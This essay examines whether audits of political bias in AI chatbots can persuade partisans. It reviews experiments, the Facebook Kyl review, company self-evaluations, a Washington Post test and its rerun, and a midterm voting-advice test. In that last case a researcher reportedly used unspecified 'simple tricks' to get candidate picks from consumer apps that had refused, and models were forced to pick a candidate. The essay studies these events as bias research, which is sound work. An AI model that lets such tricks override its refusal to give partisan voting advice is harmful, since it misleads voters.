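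Moon, Chung and Jones-Jang (2023), in *How Can We Fight Partisan Biases in the COVID-19 Pandemic?*, also reported that AI labels reduced motivated reasoning, this time for COVID-19 fact-checks. According to the University of Florida, a 2025 study by Moon and Kahlor found that AI fact-checkers could reduce the effect of partisan bias on how people read, even if they couldn't directly change minds. These results support one another, but they are not fully independent because the research teams overlap.

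Jia and Liu found no such benefit in *Algorithmic or Human Source?* (2021). They showed 511 Americans 15 headlines about Trump and attributed them to a staff reporter, an "automated journalism algorithm" or both. Participants rated each headline's slant from −5 (strongly against Trump) to +5 (strongly for Trump). The table shows the gap between the average ratings of Trump's supporters and opponents.

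| Headlines | Algorithm | Algorithm and reporter | Reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against Trump | 1.07 | 1.12 | 0.93 |
| Neutral | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| For Trump | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.18 |

The algorithm's gaps, in the first column of figures, are larger than the reporter's in every row, although the differences between bylines were not statistically significant. They should be the smallest if readers saw algorithms as impartial. Under all three bylines, Trump's supporters thought the neutral headlines leaned slightly against him, while opponents thought they leaned slightly in his favour. This is hostile media perception in its full form, and it occurred even when people thought a machine had done the writing.

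Participants also rated the algorithm less credible than the reporter (3.75 versus 4.19 on a seven-point scale). The experiment took place in January 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and some of the program-generated headlines were ungrammatical. People might respond differently now.

In *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (2025), Hoq, Facciani and Weninger asked 1,000 people to rate the accuracy of 21 political headlines. Some saw ChatGPT's assessment of each headline, and others saw a label from GroundNews, which classifies news by political leaning. Despite the paper's title, the GroundNews labels raised accuracy ratings slightly more than ChatGPT's assessments did. The labels had a smaller effect on conservatives and on headlines that went against the reader's politics, while ChatGPT's average effect was more even.

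This result gives some support to the idea of AI as an impartial messenger, but the two labels gave different types of information. ChatGPT's label was about whether a headline was accurate, while the GroundNews label was about which way it leaned, so people may have been responding to the type of information rather than its source. Another analysis in the paper found that readers' politics affected how they responded to ChatGPT. For instance, they lowered their ratings sharply when it labeled a headline from their own side inaccurate.

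Part of the conflict may come from the tasks. Checking a fact seems suited to a machine, but writing about Trump requires choices about tone and emphasis, and people may see less reason to expect a machine to be neutral there. Scoring a chatbot's slant is closer to the second task. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) describes earlier evidence on warnings from different sources as mixed. What people say they prefer also differs from how they react. In a March 2022 survey of 1,003 American adults, summarised in infoDOCKET's *New Article*, people expected fact-checkers' labels to work better than labels from algorithms or other users.

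A July 2026 experiment by He and colleagues compared neutral and partisan chatbots. When a chatbot confirmed a true headline that was far from the participant's politics, it raised trust more if the participant saw the chatbot as moderately close to their own views than if they saw it as distant. Chatbots close to the participant's own position, which resemble Berinsky's unlikely messengers here, did not do significantly better than distant ones. A moderate messenger may therefore be the safer choice for true but unwelcome claims, although the experiment relied on participants' own impressions of each chatbot's politics.

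When He and colleagues let 293 other people choose a chatbot, 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning one and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. Audiences for audits may divide in the same way if each party has its own auditors, and a credible messenger would then reach only the readers who choose to listen.

Before the AI gave its verdict, no one had told participants in these experiments that it might be politically biased, except in the case of the chatbots that He and colleagues made partisan on purpose. If AI has an advantage as a messenger, it probably comes from a belief that machines are objective, and a bias audit challenges that belief. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, people who were warned that ChatGPT opposed their party found it about a quarter less persuasive. An AI judge would probably lose some of its advantage too, but we can only guess how much.

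The loss may also depend on what the AI judge finds. A Republican who thinks all chatbots lean left has good reason to doubt an AI judge that finds no lean, but to believe one that reports a left lean, because a left-leaning judge would be more likely to hide it. AI judges may therefore persuade Republicans most when they confirm the accusation of bias, and be least useful to a company that wants to clear its name.

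### Panels that people accept when they disagree

An audit process is hardest to accept for people who dislike its result. In an experiment reported in *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) asked 3,000 Americans in July and August 2023 to rate different panels that might decide whether a social media post was harmfully misleading. Participants had to suppose that they disagreed with the panel's decision.

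Each participant saw 20 panels with randomly chosen features and rated each panel's fairness, trustworthiness and right to decide on seven-point scales. Three experts on the post's subject averaged 4.17. Fact-checkers scored almost the same, and journalists scored about 0.45 points lower. A computer algorithm scored 2.97, the head of the social media company 2.79 and a coin flip 2.78.

The last two figures suggest that audiences may distrust self-evaluations, because people considered a company's head no more legitimate a judge than chance. But the question was about moderating posts on the company's own platform, and people might trust a company's technical staff more than its chief executive. The algorithm's low score also contrasts with Chung's result. People may respond to an AI-labelled verdict in a less partisan way but still not want AI to have the authority to make it.

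Respondents rated small panels of laypeople as less legitimate than the experts but more legitimate than the algorithm. Martel and colleagues found that respondents rated panels higher when they were larger, represented the nation or balanced the parties, required members to pass a test of news knowledge, or let members discuss the posts. Panels with the best combination of these features were rated about as legitimate as the experts.

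Republicans trusted the experts less than Democrats did, but still preferred them to a basic panel of ordinary people. Larger panels whose members had passed the test and could discuss the posts scored better across the political spectrum. This is probably the most useful result for auditors, since it suggests a process that neither party rejects. However, people were rating a brief description, and they might react differently to a real panel that had just criticised their own side.

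Discussion before scoring would also create a problem for an audit, because a confident rater can influence the others, and a hundred ratings then no longer amount to a hundred independent opinions. A sensible compromise would be to collect private ratings first, let the raters discuss and rescore the difficult answers, and publish both sets of scores.

### Preregistration, open data and adversarial collaboration

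Researchers who preregister a study publish their plan before collecting data, so they can't later pick whichever method gave the result they wanted. If a preregistered test is positive for 90% of models that lean left and 10% of models that don't, a reader who saw a 50% chance that a model leans left should raise it to 90% after one positive result.

Suppose that an auditor who wants to find a left lean secretly runs five such tests with independent errors and publishes only one that shows it. If the model has no lean, the chance that at least one test will still show a left lean is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If the model does lean left, at least one test is almost certain to show it. The likelihood ratio therefore falls from 9 to about 2.4, and the reader's confidence that the model leans left should rise only to 71%. This is a real risk because auditors can choose among many models, prompts and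 question lists.

It is less clear whether partisans notice preregistration or care about it. Zhang, Drolsbach and colleagues, and Martel and colleagues all preregistered their experiments, but none tested whether telling readers this increases their trust. It is also unclear whether partisans notice or care about open data, meaning that the auditor publishes every question, answer and score. The nearest evidence comes from earlier studies, cited by He and colleagues, in which fact-checks worked better with more detail and warning labels worked better when people learned how the labels were produced.

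Few readers will download thousands of chatbot answers, but open data could still help them indirectly. A statistician whom Republicans trust could check a liberal auditor's work, and one whom Democrats trust could check a conservative auditor's. The benefit would depend on whether these statisticians do the checking and whether the people who trust them hear about it.

An outside auditor removes the most obvious reason to distrust a self-evaluation. The low standing of company heads suggests that the public would prefer an outside auditor, but Martel and colleagues did not compare one with a company using the same method. Who pays the auditor may also matter.

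In an adversarial collaboration, researchers with opposing views design a test together in advance and run it jointly. For an AI audit, a liberal and a conservative group would agree on the questions, the settings and the standard of neutrality, and each would say beforehand what result would prove it wrong. If that result occurred, the group would act as an unlikely messenger, reporting a finding against its own side.

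A joint report from opposed auditors could persuade a wary reader far more than a report from one auditor. The reader in the earlier example thought there was a 30% chance that an auditor was honest, and a report of a left lean raised their belief that the model leaned left from 50% to only 57%. Now suppose that a conservative and a liberal auditor share one test that is right 90% of the time. The reader gives each a 30% chance of being honest, and believes that a dishonest conservative always reports a left lean and a dishonest liberal always denies one. If both sign a report of a left lean, the liberal must be honest. The probability of such a report is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 if the model leans left and 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 if it does not. The likelihood ratio is 9, so the reader's belief that the model leans left rises from 50% to 90%.

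The two auditors' agreement is as convincing as a report from an auditor whose honesty is beyond doubt, even though neither has become more trustworthy. But they may not agree, and in this example the reader should expect no joint finding 70% of the time. The calculation also assumes that the auditors are genuine opponents. A Republican who suspects that the conservative partner was chosen for being easy to persuade should give a joint report much less weight. None of the experiments above tested a joint report by opponents, so the case for adversarial collaboration in audits rests on this reasoning and on Berinsky's modest result.

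### When one side is right

One objection to any remedy that needs both parties' approval is that one of them may be wrong. If a chatbot says that the 2020 election was not stolen, many Republicans may call the answer slanted. An answer that gave equal space to the claim that it was stolen might please more people, but it would mislead them. An audit that rewarded such an answer would push companies towards false balance.

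The experiments give this objection some force, because people sometimes trust inaccurate information, and a method that makes findings credible will also make mistaken ones credible. In the study of community notes, participants trusted a correction slightly less when the misleading post suited their own politics (0.58, against 0.62 when it suited the other side's). In the study by He and colleagues, chatbots raised trust in true headlines by about one point on a five-point scale when they correctly confirmed the headlines, and lowered it by about as much when they wrongly called the headlines false. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) found that AI fact-checks can leave people worse at telling true headlines from false ones.

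One reply is that auditors should test value questions and factual questions separately. Approval from both sides is a reasonable standard for answers about values, but auditors should score factual answers against the best evidence, even if one party dislikes it. They can split a mixed question, such as "Are tariffs a good idea?", into a factual question about what tariffs do and a value question about which effects matter most.

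The reply works for clear cases, but the parties also disagree about which questions are factual. An auditor could also hide a slant in the factual part by asking only about facts that embarrass one side. Opponents could reduce both problems by agreeing how to classify the questions before the test and including equal numbers of facts that are awkward for each party. If they couldn't agree how to classify a question, they could report it separately and leave it out of both scores. This procedure seems fair, but it would not satisfy someone who thinks the evidence itself comes from biased institutions.

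### An imagined audit report

Suppose two research groups, one popular with Democrats and the other with Republicans, audit a new chatbot. Neither group has endorsed a candidate. They agree on 150 value questions and 100 factual ones, and publish the questions, settings and scoring rules before they begin. A panel of 3,000 people, half from each party, rates the answers to the value questions. The panelists, who have all passed a short test of news knowledge, rate the answers privately and then discuss the disputed ones. Experts accepted by both groups check the factual answers.

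Panel members from both parties see a left lean in 45 answers, a right lean in 15 and no lean in the other 90. The experts find errors in four of the factual answers. The report explains each score in a sentence or two, links to the full answers and sources, and gives the number of balanced answers as prominently as the number of slanted ones. The Democratic-leaning group announces the result.

| Feature of the report | Nearest evidence | How well it supports the feature |
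|---|---|---|
| An explanation with each score | Drolsbach and colleagues | Fairly well: trust rose in both parties, but the gap between them did not close |
| Links to sources | *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* | Partly: the evidence is a correlation |
| Large, balanced panel with a knowledge test and discussion | Martel and colleagues | Fairly well, but participants rated hypothetical panels |
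| No endorsement of candidates | Zhang | Well as a way to avoid losing trust, but not as a way to gain it |
| Announcement by the group whose side the result hurts | Berinsky | Weakly: a small effect that faded within about a week |
| People as raters instead of an AI judge | Chung and colleagues; Jia and Liu; Martel and colleagues | The evidence conflicts |
| Prominent count of balanced answers | Hoes and colleagues | Indirectly: they found the problem but did not test this solution |
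| Preregistration and open data | None of these experiments varied them | By reasoning only |
| Opponents who design the test together | None of these experiments varied it | By reasoning only |
| Separate scores for values and facts | None of these experiments varied it | By reasoning only |

The groups could only have arranged the announcement in advance by working together, because the right messenger depends on the result. If the chatbot had leaned right, the Republican-leaning group would have been the unlikely messenger. A joint team can provide an unlikely messenger for either result, as long as the group that finds the result unwelcome keeps its promise to announce it.

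## How published audits have been received

Published audits come from companies, newspapers, researchers and activists, and few have the safeguards of the imagined audit. The people who publicly accept or reject them are mostly politicians, spokespeople and commentators, so their reactions can't show what ordinary voters believe. The reactions do show which objections critics raise, and anyone can check whether those objections are sound.

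### A review of Facebook that satisfied neither side

In 2016, Facebook was accused of bias against conservatives in its trending section. In 2018, it hired Jon Kyl, a former Republican senator, and the law firm Covington & Burling to look into similar complaints. Kyl's team interviewed about 133 conservative politicians, activists and organisations. The *Covington Interim Report* (2019) sorts their complaints into six groups: how Facebook ranked posts, its content rules, how it enforced them, its advertising rules, how it enforced those, and the politics of its staff. Kyl also listed changes that Facebook had made, including adding an appeals process for deleted posts and loosening its ban on shocking adverts, which had blocked some anti-abortion adverts showing premature babies.

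Jon Kyl's review of conservatives' complaints about Facebook did not systematically test for bias, although many people called it an audit. In an interview with Bluey (2019), *Jon Kyl Spoke to 133 Conservatives About Facebook Bias*, Kyl said Facebook had not asked his firm to determine whether the complaints were valid, which would have required examining the company's algorithms and decisions.

Each side could still find a result it liked in Kyl's report on Facebook. In *Conservatives ‘Lost Trust’ in Facebook, Independent Report Finds*, del Guidice (2019) told readers of the conservative Daily Signal that the report was about "the social media giant's liberal bias", which implied that Kyl had established such bias. The left-wing magazine Mother Jones (2019) quoted its own reporters' summary that Kyl had found no evidence of bias.

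Critics on the right found Facebook's review inadequate. Hawley (2019), in *Senator Josh Hawley Statement on Facebook’s Conservative Bias Audit*, called it "a smokescreen disguised as a solution" and said that Facebook should give a trusted outsider access to its algorithm, key documents and moderation rules. Brent Bozell, then president of the Media Research Center, a conservative media-monitoring group, called the report "empty and insulting" (quoted in The Federalist, 2019).

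Critics on the left thought Facebook should not have commissioned the review. Molloy (2019), writing for the liberal watchdog Media Matters, argued in *Facebook is gaslighting all of us with its audit* that the company had given in to the right over an imaginary bias. MediaJustice, a civil rights group, objected that the report contained no evidence of actual bias and that Facebook had run the review alongside an audit of hate speech and harassment.

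People on both sides objected to the method, and they were right. Hawley said that listening to conservatives' concerns isn't an audit, and the Mother Jones writer complained that Kyl had only talked to "a bunch of conservatives". Kyl's team chose people who had criticised Facebook or who it thought probably would. These people would have complained whether or not Facebook was biased, so the interviews are little evidence either way. Some interviewees described specific mistakes, such as the removal of passages from the Bible, but Facebook also deletes liberal posts by mistake, and Kyl had no figures to compare the two.

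Some critics then concluded that the bias was imaginary, which the review couldn't show either, because it didn't test for bias. MediaJustice cited Media Matters studies in which conservative posts did as well as other posts or better, but posts can do well even if a platform limits their reach.

Kyl's conservative record did not persuade Hawley or Bozell. They had reason to doubt the audit, because Kyl told Bluey that Facebook was a client of the firm and that the firm wanted to support it. They may also have wanted the audit to find bias. Kyl expected the left to say that conservatives had nothing useful to contribute, which was unfair to critics who complained about the missing test. According to The Washington Times (2019), Kyl also thought Facebook might never be able to do enough to satisfy its critics on the right.

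### Companies that grade their own models

OpenAI and Anthropic both published self-evaluations in late 2025. Each company gave its models a structured set of political prompts and had AI judges score the answers. OpenAI distinguished five kinds of bias, while Anthropic measured "even-handedness" and published its code so that others could repeat the test. OpenAI concluded, in a summary quoted by MRC Free Speech America (2025), that ChatGPT is largely neutral in everyday use but can show moderate bias when prompts are emotionally charged, particularly if they lean left.

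Both conservatives and liberals could find something to welcome in OpenAI's audit, which combined an admission of bias with a reassurance. MRC Free Speech America, a branch of the Media Research Center, called the admission hopeful but rejected the claim that the bias was confined to emotional prompts. Its researchers said they got biased answers to entirely neutral prompts. In one, they asked whether Republicans or Democrats were more responsible for the 2025 government shutdown and demanded a one-word answer followed by an explanation. In another, they asked who was responsible for the peace deal between Israel and Hamas.

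This objection is weak. The shutdown question is calmly worded, but it rules out the answer "both", so it can't show how ChatGPT behaves when it can answer freely. The question about the peace deal is fairer, but two prompts are too few to refute a claim about what ChatGPT usually does.

Conservatives believed only the half of OpenAI's finding that suited them, which was also the half that hurt OpenAI. This fits motivated reasoning, but it also fits reasonable distrust. A reader with no interest in politics would do the same, because a company has little reason to invent faults in its own product. Liberals' responses could help distinguish the two explanations, since a liberal who distrusts OpenAI should believe the admission too, but there is little record of liberals discussing it.

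In a blog post on the site of NEPC, an education policy centre at the University of Colorado, one sceptic argued that a company that reduces a bias admits that the bias exists and can't be eliminated. The sceptic also predicted that conservatives would call ChatGPT unbiased once it agreed with them, and that everyone else would then call it biased. The argument doesn't follow, because an error that a company can't eliminate can still be large or small. The prediction describes hostile media perception well, but the blind ratings are evidence against it, because Republicans saw much less slant when models tried to be neutral.

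The political scientist Andrew Hall made the most careful objection in *AI's Political Architecture*, where he called the two self-evaluations serious and thoughtful but compared them to students grading their own exams. His worries about shared bias and about public trust need separate answers.

The worry about shared bias is sound, but outsiders can partly test it. Because Anthropic published its code, anyone can replace its AI judge with a rival company's. If the scores barely changed, the judge would probably not be favouring its maker. Anthropic's evaluation also gave Grok, a competitor's model, 96% for even-handedness, which crude favouritism would not produce. Neither point rules out a lean that all the judges share. Khetan and Khetan's test, which used judges from three companies, did not rule it out either.

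The worry about public trust is a plausible prediction, since people in the experiment on moderation panels considered a company's head about as legitimate a judge as a coin flip. Hall also has interests, since Hall recommends user surveys, the method Hall's own team uses, and discloses paid work on unrelated matters for Meta, which competes with both companies. But a company evaluating itself has a conflict of interest whether or not readers trust Hall.

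A company that admits its models have a political lean can also lose trust on the left. The New Republic, a liberal magazine, reports that when Meta released its Llama 4 model in April 2025, it said that leading AI models had all leaned left and that the new model's lean was "comparable to Grok". The magazine's writer took this as a sign that conservatives were successfully pressing companies to move their models to the right, though a conservative could take it as an admission that the models had been biased.

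### The Washington Post test and its rerun

The Washington Post tested six models in June 2026, and most gave one-sided answers that leaned left. Mediaite reported the percentages in an article titled *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*. Gab, a right-wing social network, makes the model Arya and advertises it as conservative.

| Model | Only left-leaning arguments | Only right-leaning arguments | Both |
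|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Arya | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Claude | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini | 7% | 0% | 93% |

Mediaite added the word "huge" in the headline. It also called Grok and Gemini "by far the most balanced". That is true of Grok only if its left-leaning and right-leaning answers are counted as cancelling out, because Grok presented both sides less often than Claude or Arya did.

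On the conservative forum Free Republic, a user posted the opening of Schaul's article, and the first replies mostly agreed with it. One person wrote that ChatGPT was "so biased as to be useless" but that Grok was OK. Another blamed conservatives for leaving AI to left-wing users, who then shape what it learns. None of the first seven replies questioned the 30-word limit or mentioned the Post's reputation among conservatives, who might have been expected to distrust it.

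They had some reason to trust the Post this time, because it reported the worst result for OpenAI's model even though, as Schaul disclosed, the newspaper has a content partnership with OpenAI.

Anthropic objected that the test did not reflect how people use Claude, Google said it could not reproduce Gemini's one-sided answers, and OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings. Schaul had asked each model every question five times to check that its answers were stable, and had an AI model categorise the repeats. The AI model's categories matched the reporter's in 98% of cases.

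An independent critic then repeated the test with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, removing the Post's conditions one at a time. The table shows the share of answers that gave only left-leaning arguments.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Rerun with the Post's instructions | Similar to the Post's | 38.0% |
| Without the word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
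| Without any of the instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Also without "fringe" questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The critic got much the same result as the Post under the same conditions, so OpenAI probably failed to replicate the findings because it used different conditions. But the rerun strongly supports Anthropic's complaint. Few people tell a chatbot to answer in 30 words at the level of a 14-year-old. Without those instructions, the share of left-only answers fell by more than half for GPT-5.5 and by about three-quarters for Claude. The Post had taken its instructions from the Dartmouth and Stanford study, but that study had asked for longer answers.

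The critic suspected that the word "essay", in an instruction not to give "the essay" a title, led models to argue for one side, although the differences between wordings were within the margin of error. Sakhawat and colleagues found that the phrasing of questionnaires made little difference, so the effect of wording may depend on whether a model picks an option or writes its own answer.

The critic also removed questions whose "right-leaning" answer few Republicans support, such as one on whether to conquer new territory for its resources. A question stayed in only if at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. This is a fair correction, because a chatbot that argues against authoritarian government isn't taking the left's side if almost nobody on the right wants one. But the critic chose the 30% threshold, and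 a different one would give a different figure.

The rerun doesn't show that the models are neutral. Gemini gave both sides in 93% of its answers under the same 30-word limit, so the limit makes balance harder but not impossible. When OpenAI's model had room for only one side, it chose the left's far more often than the right's. The Post's method can also miss a lean, since it would count a model as balanced if the model described both sides and then always recommended the left's policy. The critic had AI judges look for this in the last version of the test, and they found at least some preference for the left in 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers and 29.5% of Claude's.

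The objection to the Post's method was valid for the size of the lean but not for its direction. The critic had a political reason to object, and said openly that the Post's article gave Donald Trump ammunition against AI companies. But the critic also published the 72.6% figure, which is useful to Trump. A political motive for checking a test doesn't mean the check is wrong, especially when the code is public, as it was here.

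### Forced to choose a candidate

In October 2026, less than two weeks before the midterm elections, the design studio Convovo published a test with results that both parties could object to. Tapan Parikh, a professor at Cornell University, led the work. The researchers asked Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in nearly 500 races, and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) summarises TechCrunch's original report on the test.

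Grok recommended the Republican in 92% of its answers, and GPT recommended the Democrat in 97%. The local electorate made only a small difference. GPT still chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

GPT more often looked up candidates' positions on health care and abortion, while Grok more often looked up their positions on immigration, taxes, crime and energy. For 39% of Grok's answers, its search results included a Christian conservative voter guide.

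OpenAI replied that the test used a developer interface and a prompt that demanded a recommendation, and that neither reflects what people experience in ChatGPT. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, did not respond in time. The consumer versions of both models refused to choose when the researchers asked them.

OpenAI's reply is mostly right about voting advice. The Princeton study of real accounts also found that ChatGPT almost never recommended a candidate outright. But the reply doesn't show that the model has no lean. Parikh later used simple tricks to get recommendations from the consumer apps, and those recommendations largely matched the earlier results. Parikh also argued that a lean could affect answers to less direct questions, such as which issues matter most in an election. Some people also use the model through the developer interface, because other companies build products on it.

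At TechCrunch's request, Parikh repeated the test on 30 races with internet search turned off. GPT chose the Democrat in 24 races and the Republican in one, and declined to choose in five. Grok declined in 27 and chose the Democrat in three. Parikh concluded that GPT's preference is in the model itself, while Grok's comes from what it searches for. Thirty races are a small sample, but the change in Grok is too large to be chance. The change also makes Parikh's results easier to reconcile with the Post's finding that Grok gave left-leaning arguments more often than right-leaning ones.

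Every request to Grok included about 1,240 tokens (short pieces of text) that the researchers had not written and could not read. Parikh suggested they might be hidden instructions, but they could also be routine directions for using the search tool, and nobody outside the company can tell which.

This test offers an unusual way to check whether readers are consistent, because a single method produced results in both directions. Someone who cites the figure for Grok as proof of Musk's influence, but dismisses the figure for GPT because the prompt forced a choice, is applying two standards to the same prompt. One legitimate reason to treat the figures differently is that Grok's lean disappeared without search. But that makes GPT's lean look more deeply rooted, so it can't justify dismissing only GPT's figure.

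### Auditors with a reputation

Some auditors have a political reputation before they publish an audit. Conservatives have long accused NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, of favouring liberal outlets. In September 2026, its analysts published an audit in POLITICO of how often chatbots cite partisan sites that look like local newspapers. They gave each of seven chatbots 24 election prompts involving six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites.

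Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the 168 chatbot answers cited at least one partisan news site, and that only one identified a site as partisan. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. A company trying to help the left would be unlikely to publish that comparison, so conservatives have better reason to believe it than if it had come from the Media Research Center.

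Novaknown's article led with the missing labels rather than the difference between the parties. It also pointed out that NewsGuard sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that shows its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. This is a fair reason for caution about how serious NewsGuard makes the problem sound, but it gives little reason to doubt the difference between left and right, which would not obviously help sales.

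Other objections to what people might infer from the audit are stronger. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more often. If they had published three times as many articles, a chatbot that picked articles at random would have cited them about three times as often, which is roughly what the audit found. The ranking of chatbots is also less reliable than it looks. ChatGPT cited partisan sites in 70.8% of its answers and Grok in 29.2%, a large difference, but Copilot's 54.2% and Claude's 50% are only one answer apart. And since the prompts involved particular sites, the 48.2% figure probably doesn't apply to election questions in general.

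In August, Just Facts, a research group with a conservative reputation, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude 100 multiple-choice questions meant to draw out falsehoods popular on the left or on the right. Welborn (2026), in *Artificial Ignorance*, shared the study with readers of the conservative site HotAir. The text, including the description of the study as "groundbreaking", came from an article that James Agresti, who runs Just Facts, had published three days earlier in Issues & Insights.

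The part that HotAir reprinted gives one example, a question about what share of American households with children have a child who goes hungry because of poverty on an average day. The choices were less than 1%, about 5% and about 10%. All four models correctly chose less than 1%, although the headline referred to "political falsehoods".

Testing facts avoids the problem of defining neutrality, but it gives the auditor more power over the choice of questions. The hunger question depends on the words "hunger" and "on an average day". People who quote much higher figures often mean something broader, such as families who struggle to afford enough food at some point in the year. A Democrat could accept the official figure and still object that the question treats a different measure as false. To judge the whole test, a reader would need to check whether the questions aimed at the right were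 equally strict and hard.

The Media Research Center also studies chatbots, and Fox News reported its claims that they rely on left-wing media. The center's president, David Bozell, called chatbots "the next phase of media bias". The group aims to expose liberal bias, so it would probably say little about chatbots that passed its tests. That is a reason to discount its findings, much as with the auditor in the earlier example who publishes only one test in five, but not to ignore them, because anyone can check a specific answer from a chatbot.

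### The dispute over Vance's remarks

Politicians can accuse AI developers of bias without an audit. On 1 December 2026, Vice President JD Vance spoke at Samford University in Alabama about the state of American democracy after the Republicans' midterm losses. According to webindia123's *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views* (2026), a report from the Indian news agency ANI, he said that the creators of virtually every powerful model, "with the possible exception of Elon Musk", were extremely secular and extremely progressive, and that without accountability they would put their worldview into every answer.

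As evidence, Vance said that Claude had rewritten a homeowner's security system so that it could not report an intruder's race or gender, but gave no source. Even if the story is accurate, a single case can't show how often Claude does this, whether something the homeowner asked for led to it, or whether it has anything to do with party politics.

*Biased Bots* (2026), from the talk-radio station WOAI, described the speech as a warning about "AI Indoctrination". Parker Molloy, who had attacked Facebook's review in 2019, replied from the left in *The Right’s “Liberal Bias” Con Is Alive and Well* (2026), objecting that Vance had made an exception for "the one guy who's been caught doing it".

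Molloy has a point about the exception for Musk, which is odd if Vance's worry is that owners will impose their politics on a model. Hall, who is not a partisan critic, wrote in 2025 that Musk had pushed through hasty changes to Grok that led it to adopt extreme views. But "con" goes too far if it means that chatbots have no liberal lean. Most auditors have found one, and many Democrats also saw it in the blind ratings.

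Those audits support only part of what Vance said, because a model's answers don't reveal what its builders believe or intend. The Post's test fits the theory of deliberate indoctrination rather badly, because Arya and Grok also gave left-leaning arguments more often than right-leaning ones, even though their companies' owners want the opposite. The Decoder suggests that Grok probably learned from the same data as other chatbots, or even from their answers. If so, training data can make a model lean left against its owner's wishes.

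According to The New Republic, Andrew Bailey, then the attorney general of Missouri, sent formal demand letters to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta in July 2025 because their chatbots had put Trump last when asked to rank recent presidents on antisemitism. A single ranking question is a much weaker test than any of the audits above, but it still had legal consequences. This suggests that the quality of a test may have little to do with how seriously officials take it.

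### What these cases leave out

None of these reactions came from a representative sample of Republicans or Democrats. Hawley and Vance have careers in politics, OpenAI has a product to sell, and Molloy writes opinion pieces. They may say things they privately doubt, and voters who generally agree with them may never have heard of the audit. Free Republic users are closer to ordinary partisans, but they chose to join a conservative forum and to comment.

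The record is also lopsided, because the politicians in these cases are nearly all Republicans, while the objections from the left come from writers and campaigners. Senators and columnists do different jobs, so their tone is weak evidence of how the two parties differ. People who read an audit, found it reasonable and moved on left no record, so audiences look more hostile than they probably are.

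We can't tell why somebody raised an objection by checking whether it is sound. The Media Research Center rejected Kyl's review in 2019 and OpenAI's reassurance in 2025, and promoted its own studies that found a liberal bias. Molloy rejected the bias charges against Facebook in 2019 and AI developers in 2026. Each consistently took one side, and each made at least one good point. They may have looked for faults only in findings they disliked, as Kunda's theory predicts, or each may have sincerely held one view of liberal bias for years and judged each new claim by it.

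To tell these apart, a researcher would need to compare how the same critic treats two audits with the same fault and opposite results. MRC Free Speech America required a one-word answer to its question about the shutdown, and Convovo also ruled out hedging in its question about candidates. A critic who objects to forced choices on principle should reject both. Nobody appears to have collected such pairs from published commentary and counted how often critics apply the same rule to each.
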